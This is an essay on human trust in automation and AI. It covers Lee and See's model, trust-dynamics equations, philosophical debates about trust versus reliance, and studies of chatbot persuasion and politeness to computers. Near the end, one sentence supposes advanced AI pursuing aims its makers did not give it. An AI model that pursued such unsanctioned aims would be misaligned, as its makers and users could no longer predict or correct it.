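The loop can turn a small difference in people's initial trust into a large one. Lee and See describe this in words, but an invented example can illustrate it with numbers. Two factory operators decide each morning whether to use an automatic controller, which deserves a trust of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each uses it only if their trust is at least 0.5. The first operator starts at 0.52 and the second at 0.48. Suppose each day of use closes a fifth of the gap between an operator's trust and 0.9. The first operator uses the controller every day, and his trust rises to 0.60 after one day and 0.78 after five. The second never switches it on, so he learns nothing about it and stays at 0.48. Lee and See suggest that the trust of an operator who doesn't use the automation might even decline, which would make his rejection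 of it harder to reverse.

In this example, using the machine corrects the first operator's trust, but this does not always happen. People tend to monitor a machine less when they trust it highly, so they may miss its faults and come to trust it even more.

Much depends on whether a person can observe the machine without relying on it. An operator can look at a display that highlights possible targets and still make up her own mind. But she can't see how an automatic controller runs a pump unless she lets it. Insurance advice is somewhere in between. A customer can read it without following it, but to judge it she would have to compare the policies herself.

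Trust also takes time to change, as Lee and Moray found when they introduced faults into a simulated process plant. An operator may therefore rely on a machine just after it fails and reject it just after a repair. Lee and See think such delays make reliance unstable.

A person's first decision to use a machine depends partly on how trusting she is in general, but trusting people are not necessarily more prone to misuse. Lee and See cite a study in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman gave people a questionnaire on complacency about automation and then had them monitor a machine of constant reliability. Those who scored high on complacency detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for those who scored low. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do, but they say this needs more research. High expectations can also lead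 to disuse. Dzindolet and colleagues found that people who expected automation to be perfect could reject it when it turned out not to be.

### Reservations about treating machines like people

Lee and See drew much of their model from research on trust between people, and they warn that this research may not apply to machines, because automation has no intentions. This is a particular problem for purpose, because loyalty, benevolence and shared values are central to trust between people. They answer that a machine embodies its designers' intentions, and add that people may attribute motives to a machine anyway, especially if it talks. The first answer implies that the designers are being trusted, and the second that the machine is. Lee and See do not choose between them.

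Trust between people also goes both ways. A broker may treat a customer well because he knows the customer is deciding whether to trust him, but the automation that Lee and See had in mind has no such awareness. They cite an experiment in which Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan asked people to run a simulated pasteurisation plant. Some could hand control of a pump to an automatic controller, and others to what they thought was another operator but was really the same controller. People who believed that others saw them as untrustworthy were more likely to delegate to the supposed operator, but this belief did not affect delegation to the controller. Trust was also more strongly related to delegation when people knew they were working with a machine. Lewandowsky and colleagues suggested that people feel solely responsible when they work with a machine but share responsibility with a human partner.

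Yet in both conditions trust fell quickly when the trustee's performance declined. The experiment therefore gives some support to both Lee and See's model and their caution about it.

Another difficulty, which has grown since 2004, is that the model suits a person who supervises a machine with a well-defined task. In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, Chiou and Jessica Lee (not John Lee, who wrote the 2004 review with Katrina See) observe that increasingly capable and interactive AI systems have challenged this picture. Everyone in a dairy knows what a pump controller is for, but when one system does many tasks for many people, its users may find it much harder to say what the designer intended, and so to judge its purpose in Lee and See's sense.

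### Designing for appropriate trust

Lee and See begin their advice to designers with "Design for appropriate trust, not greater trust." Adding photographs or a friendly voice to a machine may increase trust without improving its performance, which may lead to misuse. They are particularly wary of synthetic conversation partners, because people may expect a machine that speaks like a person to have a person's abilities.

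Most of their other recommendations follow the three bases. Designers should show the machine's past performance and how it depended on the situation. They should simplify its algorithms or reveal intermediate results that operators can understand, though Lee and See leave open how much capability is worth giving up for simplicity. They should also show the machine's purpose "in a way that relates to the users' goals". This wording is better than Lee and See's definition of purpose, which leaves out the users' goals.

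Some evidence suggests that such measures help. Wickens and colleagues found that when pilots knew a display predicting aircraft movements was not fully reliable, they divided their attention appropriately between it and the raw data. Experience can also help. In a flight simulation by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, automation monitored the engines while participants did other tasks. Those who had to take over the monitoring for 10 minutes were substantially better afterwards at noticing when the automation failed.

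Lee and See also want designers and trainers to consider what workers tell each other about a machine. When several people share responsibility for it, each needs some idea of whether the others trust it appropriately. Lee and See call this "meta trust". For example, an operator who knows that the next shift overtrusts a controller might warn them about a fault she would otherwise leave them to find.

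This advice is for designers who want users' trust to match how trustworthy the system is. A factory owner normally wants the same, since misuse and disuse of a controller both cost money. But the maker of the slanted program earns more when customers overtrust it. To follow the advice, the maker would have to publish what the program's mistakes cost customers and admit that it ranks policies by commission. The maker has no commercial reason to do this unless a regulator or a competitor forces it.

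## The view that trust in machines follows their performance

According to the performance view, people judge a machine mostly by what it does. They trust it because it works, trust it less when it fails and regain their trust when it works again. A customer can judge an insurance program this way even if they can't expect its maker to explain its purpose. The best evidence for this view comes from experiments in the 1990s in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and rated their trust in it as parts of it failed.

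A single measurement can't show how trust changes. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) note in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* that most researchers gave people a questionnaire at the end of the experiment, and only a few treated trust as something that strengthens or decays. The researchers in the pasteurisation experiments measured trust repeatedly.

### The pasteurisation experiments

Lee and Moray studied trust with a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant, whose operator could use automatic controllers or take over by hand. In their first experiment, published in 1992, each participant completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after every trial, according to *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*.

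Some of the faults were temporary, and others continued. After a temporary fault, trust declined over several trials and then recovered over several more. Lee and See report that during a continuing fault, trust declined until the operators understood the fault and learned to work around it. The operators could then get good results from the plant again, although the controller had not improved.

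Trust did not recover fully when the controller became reliable again. Lee and See suggest this is partly because an operator who has switched to manual control can't see how well the automatic controller would have done. A fault in one controller did not reduce trust in similar but independent controllers.

Participants also rated the plant's predictability, its dependability and their faith in it, which Lee and See treat as measures of performance, process and purpose respectively. Changes in how well the plant ran explained more of the variation in the predictability ratings than in the other two. The presence of a fault affected the dependability ratings most. This is roughly what we would expect if people used the scales as intended, since a poor result is evidence about the plant's output and a fault is evidence about how it works inside.

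In *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (1996), Muir and Moray report two experiments on a similar simulated plant. Operators based their trust mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. They used the automation when they trusted it, worked by hand when they distrusted it, and monitored it less the more they trusted it.

Two of Muir and Moray's findings complicate the view that trust follows performance. Any sign of incompetence in the machine significantly reduced operators' trust, even if it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. The operators were apparently judging how well the machine did its job, and the plant's output is only part of the evidence for that. With a few notable exceptions, trust also changed very little with experience, which doesn't fit well with the idea that it keeps following performance.

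Distrust also spread slightly further than in Lee and Moray's experiment. When operators came to distrust one function of a component, they trusted another function of the same component less, but they did not lose trust in independent components. If a pump delivers the wrong amount, it is reasonable to doubt its display as well, but there is no new reason to doubt the heater next to it.

### An equation for trust over time

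Lee and See describe the gradual loss and recovery of trust with a first-order differential equation. In such an equation, trust changes at a rate proportional to the gap between its present level and the level it is heading for. If *T* is trust, *T\** is the level at which it would settle given how the machine now performs, and τ is a time constant, then

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{T^* - T}{\tau}$$

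and, starting from a trust of *T*₀,

$$T(t) = T^* + (T_0 - T^*)\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

Suppose an operator trusts a pump at 8 out of 10 when it develops a fault that would eventually bring his trust down to 4, with a time constant of three trials. His trust is about 6.9 after one trial, 5.5 after three and 4.5 after six. It falls by 1.1 points on the first trial but by only 0.6 on the third. If an engineer repairs the pump after the third trial and his trust starts to rise back towards 8, it reaches about 7.1 after three more trials.

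The time constant is the number of trials it takes to close about 63% of the gap. With a time constant of one trial, an operator's trust would fall to 5.5 after a single trial. He would notice a real fault sooner but would also overreact to a single bad trial from a good pump.

Lee and Moray's own equation works in steps, one trial at a time. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) gives its form as

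$$T(t) = \phi_1 T(t-1) + A_1 P(t) + A_1 \phi_2 P(t-1)$$

where *P* is performance. The coefficient φ₁ is the share of the last trial's trust that carries over, *A*₁ is the weight of performance on the present trial, and φ₂ sets how much performance on the previous trial still counts.

When φ₂ is zero, the equation reproduces the exponential curve. With a time constant of three trials, φ₁ is about 0.717. A trust level of 8 then contributes 5.73 to trust on the next trial, so trust stays at 8 if the healthy pump's performance adds 2.27 on every trial. If a fault halves that contribution to 1.13, trust falls to 6.9 after one trial and eventually settles at 4.

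This equation gives good and bad performance equal weight, but Lee and See conclude from other research, including Muir and Moray's, that a machine's worst behaviour influences trust the most. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) switches between several linear equations so that trust can fall faster than it recovers. If the operator above had a time constant of six trials for recovery, then three trials after the repair his trust would be 6.5 instead of 7.1.

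The equation also gives the fiftieth trial as much influence as the first. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) reports that a Bayesian model predicted people's trust ratings better than a linear model of Lee and Moray's type, even though both used only the robot's record of performance. One likely reason is that trust stabilises as people get to know a robot, which the linear model can't represent. The linear model can also predict trust above the top of the scale, so researchers have to cap its predictions.

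These corrections are compatible with the performance view, because performance still drives trust in all of these models. The corrections only change how fast trust responds to performance. But a model that includes performance as the only cause of trust can't rule out other causes.

### Self-confidence and the decision to use a machine

Lee and Moray needed to measure operators' trust in themselves as well as in the machine to explain why they switched a controller on or off. Operators tended to choose manual control when they were confident in their own skill and had little trust in the controller, and were more inclined to leave the work to the controller when their self-confidence was low.

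Suppose the operator whose trust falls from 8 towards 4 takes over as soon as he trusts the pump less than himself. If his self-confidence is 6, he takes over after the third trial, when his trust has fallen to 5.5. If it is 7, he takes over after the first. An observer who recorded only when two such operators switched to manual control might think that the more self-confident operator had lost trust faster, although their trust was identical throughout.

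Gao and Lee (2006) turned this into a fuller model in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*. They apply the same first-order formula to trust and self-confidence, and the operator's preference for automatic control reflects the difference between the machine's capabilities and his own. He switches only when this preference passes a threshold, so small changes don't make him switch back and forth. If the operator with a self-confidence of 6 switched only when his trust fell a full point below it, he would keep using the faulty pump until the fifth trial.

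A person can judge some automation, such as a photocopier's sorting function, only by using it. In Gao and Lee's model, if she stops using it, her belief about what it can do drifts back to her initial belief. So even a model built around performance has to include an initial belief that comes from something other than performance.

Other research that Lee and See cite suggests that self-confidence is often a poor guide. In a study by Liu, Fuld and Wickens, people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well. In a study of a vehicle navigation aid, the aid's errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city, where they were confident of finding their own way. Self-confidence may therefore affect trust as well as the decision to use a machine, although Lee and Moray found in their 1994 analysis that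 operators' trust in a controller was independent of their self-confidence.

Lee and See write that a time-series equation, also from this work, accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in operators' reliance on the automation, which is the performance view's most impressive figure. Because it directly follows their account of how trust changes over time, a reader could easily take it to mean that trust alone explains most of people's use of a machine.

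The abstract of John Lee's dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), reports that a model combining trust, self-confidence and individual biases explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in the use of three automatic controllers. A further experiment with different faults showed that the biases corresponded to the operators' general attitudes towards automation. Some operators evidently preferred automatic or manual control for reasons other than the controller's record or their own skill.

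The model was also autoregressive, meaning it used past values to predict present ones. Operators who used a controller on one trial probably tended to use it on the next, so some of the fit may reflect habit. The result is still good evidence that trust and self-confidence together help predict what people do, but it does not show how much of that trust came from performance.

### Why a small fault can cost more trust than a large one

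Lee and See report from Muir and Moray's experiments and a later study that a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large fault that produced a constant error. These findings suggest that trust does not depend only on the size of a machine's errors.

A constant error is easier to tolerate because the operator can correct for it. Suppose one pump always delivers 20 litres a minute less than its setting, and another delivers anywhere from 5 litres less to 5 litres more. An operator who needs 100 litres a minute can set the first pump to 120 and get exactly what he needs. No setting of the second pump guarantees 100 litres, although its largest error is only a quarter of the first pump's. V. A. Riley similarly found that people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault in advance.

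This fits the performance view if "performance" means how well the machine helps its user reach a goal, rather than how closely its output matches what its maker promised. Trust also falls when a machine works well but not in the way the operator expected. A surprise seems to reduce trust partly because the operator learns that he can't predict the machine as well as he thought.

Researchers disagree about how unreliable a machine has to be before people stop trusting it. Some evidence suggests that trust drops quickly once reliability falls below a certain level, but Lee and See collect estimates of 90%, 70% and 60% for that level. They conclude that the threshold depends heavily on the machine and the situation. People also trust a machine more if it starts out reliable and gets worse than if it starts out unreliable and improves.

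However, the evidence that different kinds of fault affect trust differently is weaker than it may appear. In *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, Jieun Lee (2020) repeated Muir and Moray's tasks on a new simulation of a milk pasteurisation plant, first with 12 male students and later with engineering students. She concluded that neither a failure nor its type necessarily had much effect on trust in these tasks. She did confirm that trust grows as people use a machine, and that trust lost after a fault can return if the machine then works without error.

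### Trust before experience

One objection to the performance view is that people often trust a machine before they have seen it do anything. Hoff and Bashir accounted for this in a 2015 review by dividing trust in automation into layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust, and situational trust depends on the circumstances and the person's state at the time. Initial learned trust comes from what the person knows about the machine before using it, for example from an advertisement, and dynamic learned trust comes from using it. The pasteurisation experiments are mainly about dynamic learned trust. A customer choosing her first insurance program has none, so the performance view explains little about her choice unless she has heard how the program did for other people.

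Muir and Moray found that operators began with faith, the reverse of the order Muir had predicted. This seems to support the objection, since people can hardly infer their initial faith from a record of good performance.

Lee and See answer that the bases of trust are levels, not stages, so trust can start from any of them, as it did for these operators, who had read what the machine was for. Similarly, people in a study by Nass and Moon thought a television set that showed only news had better content than one that showed many kinds of programme, apparently because it was labelled a "specialist". When workers begin with trial and error, as the workers Zuboff studied did when they adapted to new technology, trust develops in the order Muir predicted, with understanding next and faith last.

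This answer preserves a limited form of the performance view. People base their trust on what they have read or heard before they use a machine, and on its performance as they gain experience. But it also means that almost any order would fit Lee and See's account, so Muir and Moray's result can't be evidence for that account in particular.

The result itself is also in doubt. In Jieun Lee's replications, dependability was generally the best predictor of trust throughout use of the machine, including at the beginning for untrained users. The participants in her first replication also used automatic control more than manual control, unlike Muir and Moray's. In *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, Long, Lee and colleagues (2022) saw the failure to replicate as a reason to try again. With as few as 12 students in a study, chance may explain some of the differences, and today's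 students are probably more used to automation than people were in the 1990s.

Whether a finding that dependability matters most supports the performance view depends on how dependability is classified. Lee and See group it with process and integrity, so the finding would seem to favour intent over ability. But a dependable pump is simply one that keeps working, and participants in these experiments had no reason to attribute that to honesty.

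### Machines with no conflicting aims

A more serious objection is that these experiments could hardly have traced differences in trust to anything but performance, because the machines differed only in performance. The researchers varied how well the controllers worked and, in the tasks that Jieun Lee replicated, how the pumps' displays behaved. None of the faults they describe gave a machine an aim that conflicted with the operator's.

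The instructions may have made this worse. Lee and Moray told participants, "You will be asked to assess the plant's performance based on four criteria", one of which was trust. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, which quotes the instructions, warns that this wording may have led people to base their trust on performance and ignore other considerations. A participant who thought the plant's maker was dishonest would have had no obvious place to record that belief.

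Muir's model did include something closer to intent, because it combined the stages of trust with Barber's account of what people expect from each other, which includes fiduciary duty. Jieun Lee adapted the questionnaire that Muir and Moray had used and compared ratings of the pump's competence and responsibility with overall trust. But these ratings don't show what happens when responsibility itself varies. If the pump's aims are the same in every condition, participants can only guess at its responsibility from how well it pumps.

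A defender of the performance view can reply that most automation is like the pump. The owner of a juice factory, the operator and the maker of the controller all want safe juice, so there is usually no reason to think about anyone's motives. People may even treat a human colleague this way when the task is the same. In Lewandowsky and colleagues' pump experiment in *The dynamics of trust*, the link between trust and delegation was weaker for supposed human partners but otherwise the same. The defender can conclude that the experiments show what trust depends on when aims don't conflict, and that aims don't conflict in much of the work machines do.

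The defender can also argue that a bad aim eventually shows up in performance, since customers of the slanted insurance program lose more than customers of the erratic one.

But this requires a lot of feedback. Lee and Moray's participants had 60 trials over three days and could see the results. Someone who buys five policies has a 59% chance of getting no bad advice from either program, and if she does get some, she may not find out until she makes a claim. Her trust could follow performance exactly as the equation describes and still end up the same for both programs.

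It is also unclear whether good performance would raise trust in a machine that people knew was working against them. Good performance hardly raised trust in the selfish receivers in Zheng et al.'s first investment game, but those students were not judging a controller. A proper test of the performance view would have to vary a machine's skill and aims separately, as that game did with its receivers.

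## The view that only the people behind a machine have intentions

Some philosophers would object that a machine has no aims, so an experimenter could vary only the aims of the people who built or operated it. On this view, a customer who says she distrusts the slanted insurance program really distrusts the company that set it to rank policies by commission.

The argument starts from the idea that trusting someone means depending on their good will, or on their sense of what they owe us, as well as expecting them to perform. A machine has no will and owes nobody anything, so people can rely on it, wisely or foolishly, but they can't trust it. If they trust or distrust anyone, it is the people who made or operate the machine.

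Mayer and colleagues also required a trustee to have a will, but for them it was enough that the trustor perceived one. These philosophers ask whether the trustee really has one. They think a customer who rates a program as caring is mistaken, so a survey full of such ratings would not refute them.

### Trust and reliance

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier considers people who must keep buying food from their local shop after someone has deliberately poisoned some of it. They no longer trust their fellow shoppers, but they still rely on them, perhaps counting on a new security guard to frighten off poisoners.

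For Baier, trust is reliance on another person's good will, as distinct from reliance on their habits, their fear, or a motive that has nothing to do with us. People often rely on someone in both ways at once. Customers may rely on a shopkeeper's concern for his profits and also trust him to want them unharmed, at least as long as this doesn't conflict with his profits. The maker of the slanted program faces the same conflict between profit and the customer's good.

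The usual sign of trust is how people feel when they are let down. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. Baier writes that they might have been disappointed if he had slept in one day, but he would not have betrayed them. Other philosophers have applied this test to machines. Holton wrote in 1994 that we feel betrayed when someone we trust lets us down, but only disappointed when a machine does. Jones wrote in 1996 that we can rely on an old car but can trust only things that have wills.

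### Ryan's argument about AI

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, disagrees with a European Commission expert group that wanted people to be able to trust both AI technology and the organisations behind it. He breaks trust into five parts. The trustor is confident that the trustee will do something, believes they are competent to do it, is vulnerable to them, may feel betrayed if they fail, and expects them to act from a certain kind of motive.

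Ryan accepts that AI can meet the conditions of confidence, competence and vulnerability. A passenger in a self-driving car is vulnerable to it, and if the car can't yet drive safely, engineers may be able to improve its driving. He thinks AI doesn't meet the conditions of betrayal and motive.

Philosophers disagree about which motive trust requires. On what Ryan calls the affective account, the trustee acts out of good will and is moved by the thought that someone is counting on him. Ryan argues that engineers can program a machine to imitate this, but the machine feels nothing, so its decisions don't matter to it. On the normative account, the trustee acts as he ought to, and others can hold him responsible if he doesn't. Ryan contends that nobody can hold an AI responsible.

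The rational account treats trust as a prediction about what the trustee will do, so it doesn't require the trustee to have any motive. AI can satisfy this account, but Ryan thinks the account describes reliance rather than trust. He borrows Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict his behaviour, but they don't trust him if they know why he behaves well.

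Ryan also discusses a story by Tavani, who imagines telling a robot chauffeur to drive through a red light because his wife needs to get to hospital. The robot refuses. Tavani feels let down but admits it would be unfair to say the robot betrayed him, since its programming left it no choice.

Ryan's argument covers only AI built for limited tasks. Many people now use systems that do far more, but doing more doesn't by itself give a system feelings or make it responsible for anything.

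Ryan's practical worry is that calling AI trustworthy lets companies avoid blame. *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (2022) raises the same concern about assigning responsibility to something that can't bear it. Ryan would rather talk about "reliable AI" and ask whether the organisations that use it are trustworthy.

Part of this dispute is about what "trust" means. Under Lee and See's definition, for example, an operator can trust a pump. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, point out that philosophers don't agree on which relationships are examples of trust, so they can't choose between definitions by checking them against examples. Ryan rejects the rational account partly because it leaves out betrayal, but its supporters would deny that trust has to include betrayal.

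### Thinner notions of trustworthy technology

Nickel (2011), in *Trust in Technological Systems*, defends a kind of trust that doesn't require the trustee to have motives. On his account, someone who trusts a machine is willing to rely on it for something she values, thinks it is worth relying on, and feels entitled to its performance. This entitlement is an expectation that the machine ought to work, but it doesn't imply that any person has a duty to make it work.

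Nickel's evidence is that people get angry with machines. Someone who bets on heads and loses has no reason to be angry with the coin. But if a vending machine rejects her coin, she may reasonably feel frustrated with the coin, because it is supposed to work as money. Nickel argues that a failed prediction would only puzzle her, so her frustration must come from a richer expectation. However, people also get angry when they stub a toe on a table. Nickel claims only that the attitude exists and makes some sense, not that it is ultimately justified.

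He also argues that trust in a machine is not just trust in its maker. When he turns the key in his Honda, he relies on the ignition to fire. Honda's employees don't fire it, so he can't be trusting them to fire it. A defender of the people-behind-the-machine view can answer that he relies on the ignition but trusts the employees to have built it carefully. Nickel's *Trust in engineering* describes a similar arrangement, in which people rely directly on machines and engineers "stand behind" them.

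Entitlement could explain what is wrong with the slanted program without mentioning motives. Nickel bases entitlement mainly on what a machine is for, which includes what its maker created it to do and probably advertised it to do. The maker created the slanted program to earn commission, but a customer who saw it advertised as a way to find the best policy could feel entitled to good advice. If she asked why she wasn't getting it, though, the answer would involve the maker's intentions.

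*Beyond the algorithm* describes a related account by Simion and Kelp, who derive a machine's obligations from its functions. Some functions come from the designer's intentions and others from a history of successful performance. A machine is trustworthy if it is strongly disposed to fulfil both kinds of function. Good will can make a trustee more trustworthy, but Simion and Kelp don't require it.

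Zanotti and colleagues defend "trustworthy AI" because they think reliability leaves out too much. One of their examples is software that detects skin cancer. In tests, such programs often match or outperform doctors, but some do significantly worse on dark skin. Developers choose the training images, and a poor choice can harm patients even if nobody intends to. Zanotti and colleagues therefore want trustworthy AI to be reliable and to meet ethical requirements such as fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy. They treat this as a separate notion from trust between people.

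This has a practical advantage, since an inspector could fault the slanted program for ranking policies by commission without proving what its maker wanted. Ryan could agree with the inspector and object only to the word "trustworthy".

### Functionality, helpfulness and reliability

Researchers in information systems, the study of how people and organisations use software, face a more practical version of this problem. They want to measure trust with questionnaires, but it is odd to ask whether a spreadsheet wishes its user well. McKnight and colleagues (2011), in *Trust in a specific technology*, adapted Mayer's factors to technology. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, pair competence with functionality, benevolence with helpfulness, and integrity with reliability.

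The replacements suit objects without motives, but in their everyday senses they leave out most of what perceived intent covers. The slanted program could be very helpful, giving clear instructions and answering every question, while steering customers to expensive policies. It could also be perfectly reliable, since it ranks policies by commission every time. Customers might well rate the erratic program less reliable, even though it costs them far less.

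A questionnaire that replaces integrity with reliability cannot distinguish a principled trustee from a consistently selfish one. It also needs a separate question about whether people think the machine works for them or for somebody else.

Researchers could recover the missing information by asking about the maker separately. *What is trust in technology?* describes several connected things that people may trust when they use a technology, each with its own counterparts of ability, benevolence and integrity. If asked about both, a customer might give the program a high score for functionality and its maker a low score for integrity.

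### The same chatbot with two nationalities

Liu and colleagues tested whether people's beliefs about a chatbot's maker affect how much they trust the chatbot and how much it persuades them. In April 2026 they recruited a sample of American adults matched to the population on age, sex and ethnicity, and analysed results from 403 of them. Some read a description of "DiscoveryAI", a language model from a new American company, while others read the same description of "ZhengheAI", from a new Chinese company. All of them then talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o.

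Before the conversation, participants rated statements about their trust in the model on a scale from 1 to 7. Some measured "functionality trust", which is about competence. Others, such as the statement that the model "likely cares about our well-being", measured "human-like trust", which combines benevolence and integrity.

Each participant debated either the claim that some government surveillance is necessary for national security or the claim that social media makes people stupid. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after three rounds of debate with the chatbot, which was instructed to argue against their initial opinion.

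The Chinese label lowered human-like trust but not functionality trust. The effect was small, at 0.26 standard deviations. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who thought the model was American would give the higher rating about 57% of the time.

The label had no detectable effect on persuasion. On a scale where 100 meant full agreement with the chatbot's side, participants moved from 25 to 36 on average. Every participant had a debate, so it isn't clear how much of this change the debate caused, but this doesn't affect the comparison between labels. Participants also conceded points about equally often to both versions. Only 10 of their 1,209 messages disparaged the chatbot or its origin, and the two groups sent these at about the same rate.

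The trust ratings give some support to the idea that people judge a machine by who made it. Participants had not yet seen the model do anything, and only its name and the maker's nationality differed. But the statements were about the model, so the ratings can't show whether participants were thinking of the company or imagined that the model itself had loyalties.

The result on persuasion is harder to interpret, because the before-and-after ratings only let Liu and colleagues rule out a difference of 0.28 standard deviations or more. The label's effect on trust was smaller than that, so they could have missed an effect on persuasion of about the same size. They also had another language model score the transcripts for how far each participant's stated position moved during the debate, and those scores let them rule out differences as small as 0.20.

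Persuasion is also a poor proxy for reliance. Someone can judge an argument about social media without trusting its source, but a customer who doesn't know the market can't judge an insurance recommendation that way. The participants also didn't choose their chatbot, and a customer's doubts about a maker might matter most when she is choosing one. Liu and colleagues note that neither topic involved a conflict between American and Chinese interests. The label might matter more if the chatbot argued for something that would benefit China.

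Liu and colleagues cite a contrary result by DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), who found that language models were less persuasive when people perceived them as politically biased. They suggest that Americans may feel more immediate hostility towards political opponents at home than towards China. Another possible explanation is that people can know a company's nationality without knowing what it wants, whereas people who perceive bias already have an idea of what the advice is steering them towards.

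Among people who discussed surveillance with the supposedly Chinese model, those with more functionality trust moved further towards its side, while those with more human-like trust moved less. Liu and colleagues suggest that participants who saw the model as sincere may have thought it was sincerely acting for a rival country. They found this pattern in only one of their four conditions, in an unplanned analysis, so it may be a coincidence.

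### Objections and replies

Users rarely know what a machine's maker wants. A driver may follow her navigation system for years without thinking about the people who programmed it. Baier's account allows that she trusts these people, strange as that seems, because Baier thinks trust can be unconscious. Baier also thinks trust can be reasonable if the trustor has no good grounds to expect ill will or indifference.

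Users can sometimes get better evidence than that. Nickel suggests showing them that a maker will suffer if its product fails, for example through a fine or a damaged reputation. Independent organisations that share the users' values can also stake their reputations on the product. Nickel imagines someone who joins a social network because her friends have had no privacy problems there. One friend then exposes her own details by mistake and blames the site. The newcomer may stop trusting the site unless she also knows that an independent body has checked its privacy standards.

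But evidence of this kind weakens the contrast between makers and machines. A company that behaves well because it fears a fine is like Potter's employer, so by Baier's definition its customers only rely on it. If large companies seldom give customers evidence of a better motive, most customers have grounds to rely on both the program and its maker but not to trust either. Ryan could reply that people in a company can at least care about their customers and that customers can hold the company responsible when it harms them, while neither is true of the program.

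Another difficulty is that a machine may do things its makers never intended. Matthias argued in 2004 that it would be unfair to hold people responsible for what learning machines do, because nobody has enough control over them. Ryan answers that companies are already responsible for making sure their products don't cause harm, and that a product's greater autonomy doesn't change this. If carmakers could blame a crash on the car's own decisions, they could release cars faster, but the cars would be less safe. He accepts that responsibility may make AI companies more cautious and thinks it should.

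This is a good answer about blame, but it does little to help a passenger before she gets into the car. Its makers' good intentions don't tell her what the car will do if they can't predict it themselves. She has to ask whether they could foresee problems and test for them, which is a question about their ability. The difficulty would be greater with advanced AI that pursued aims its makers had not given it.

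One machine may also have several parties behind it. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* treats "trusting AI" as a metaphor for trusting the people who design or use it. But a doctor might use a diagnostic program to find the right treatment, while its designer built it to sell more scans. The patient could have good reason to trust the doctor and distrust the designer, and would still have to decide whether to trust the diagnosis.

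Buechner and Tavani argue that people can trust a whole network, including its artificial agents. They give the example of an auction on eBay, which involves developers, financial advisers and technical support staff. Ryan replies that users rely on eBay's website and algorithms but trust the company or the people in it. Buechner and Tavani also say that a passenger can resent an airline for bad service without resenting any particular employee. Ryan responds that if she can trust the airline without trusting each employee, she can also trust it without trusting its software.

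His reply works best when one company is responsible for the whole service. But one company might write a program that ranks insurance policies, a bank might put it on its website, and a dozen insurers might pay commission on the sales. Baier's analysis is useful here because it separates what the trustor entrusts to each party. The customer could trust the bank with her personal details and the programmers with the calculations, but nobody with the choice of policy. To divide her trust sensibly, she would need to know what each party controls, and above all who decided how the program ranks policies.

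## The view that people judge the machine's own intentions

Most customers deciding whether to trust an insurance program's ranking would probably form an opinion of the program itself, for example that it is trying to sell them something. Few would first trace the ranking back to a bank, a programmer and a dozen insurers. On the view that people judge the machine's own intentions, customers really believe the program has such motives. People ascribe motives to machines and trust them accordingly, whether or not machines can have any.

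This view is a claim about human psychology, so Ryan's argument that AI has no motives doesn't refute it. To support it, studies must show that people think the machine wants something, not just that they react to machines much as they react to each other. Much of the research doesn't test whether people think this.

### Politeness to computers

The best-known evidence comes from Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, whose research in the 1990s produced the theory that "computers are social actors". They argued that human brains evolved in a world where only living things, mostly other humans, behaved socially, so a machine that praises someone's work sets off reactions that evolved for dealing with people. Reeves and Nass claimed that "*All* people automatically and unconsciously respond socially and naturally to media", whatever their age or knowledge.

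In 1994, Nass and colleagues published an experiment based on the fact that people usually judge someone more kindly to his face than to a third party. Students at Stanford took a lesson on a desktop computer, which showed them 20 facts about American culture and then gave them a 12-question test. Every student then saw a score of 8 correct answers and praise for the computer's teaching. The students rated the session, some on the same computer and others on an identical one in another room. The computer had no face or voice and never called itself "I". Even so, students who answered on the same computer gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 10, compared with 4.5 for the others. Each group had only 10 students, but the difference was about one and a half standard deviations, which is very large.

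In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) repeated the experiment with the original scripts and 132 participants at a Dutch university. Both groups' answers averaged 5.7. An experiment of this size could miss a small effect, but the result is hard to reconcile with a difference much larger than 0.3 standard deviations. In 1994, answers had also varied less among students who used the same computer, which Nass and colleagues took as a sign of white lies. Heyselaar found no such difference in variation.

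Heyselaar argues that the effect depends on novelty. The students of the early 1990s used computers mainly for e-mail and word processing, so a computer that taught and praised was new to them. Reactions to other machines have faded similarly. In one study Heyselaar cites, people talked to a chatbot over three weeks and liked it less with each conversation.

*Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, a preprint, reports that adults aged 18 to 29 no longer respond to computers socially, while older adults still do, particularly those aged 43 to 51. This only partly fits the novelty explanation, because people in their forties have used computers for decades. The social response may depend on how new computers were when a person first encountered them.

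Another explanation is that participants were polite in both conditions. Heyselaar points out that people now tend to assume computers share data through the cloud, so participants may have thought the first computer would see what they typed into the second. The averages are consistent with this, since both groups in the replication scored about the same as the polite group in 1994. But participants in the two studies came from different countries and generations, so the match is weak evidence.

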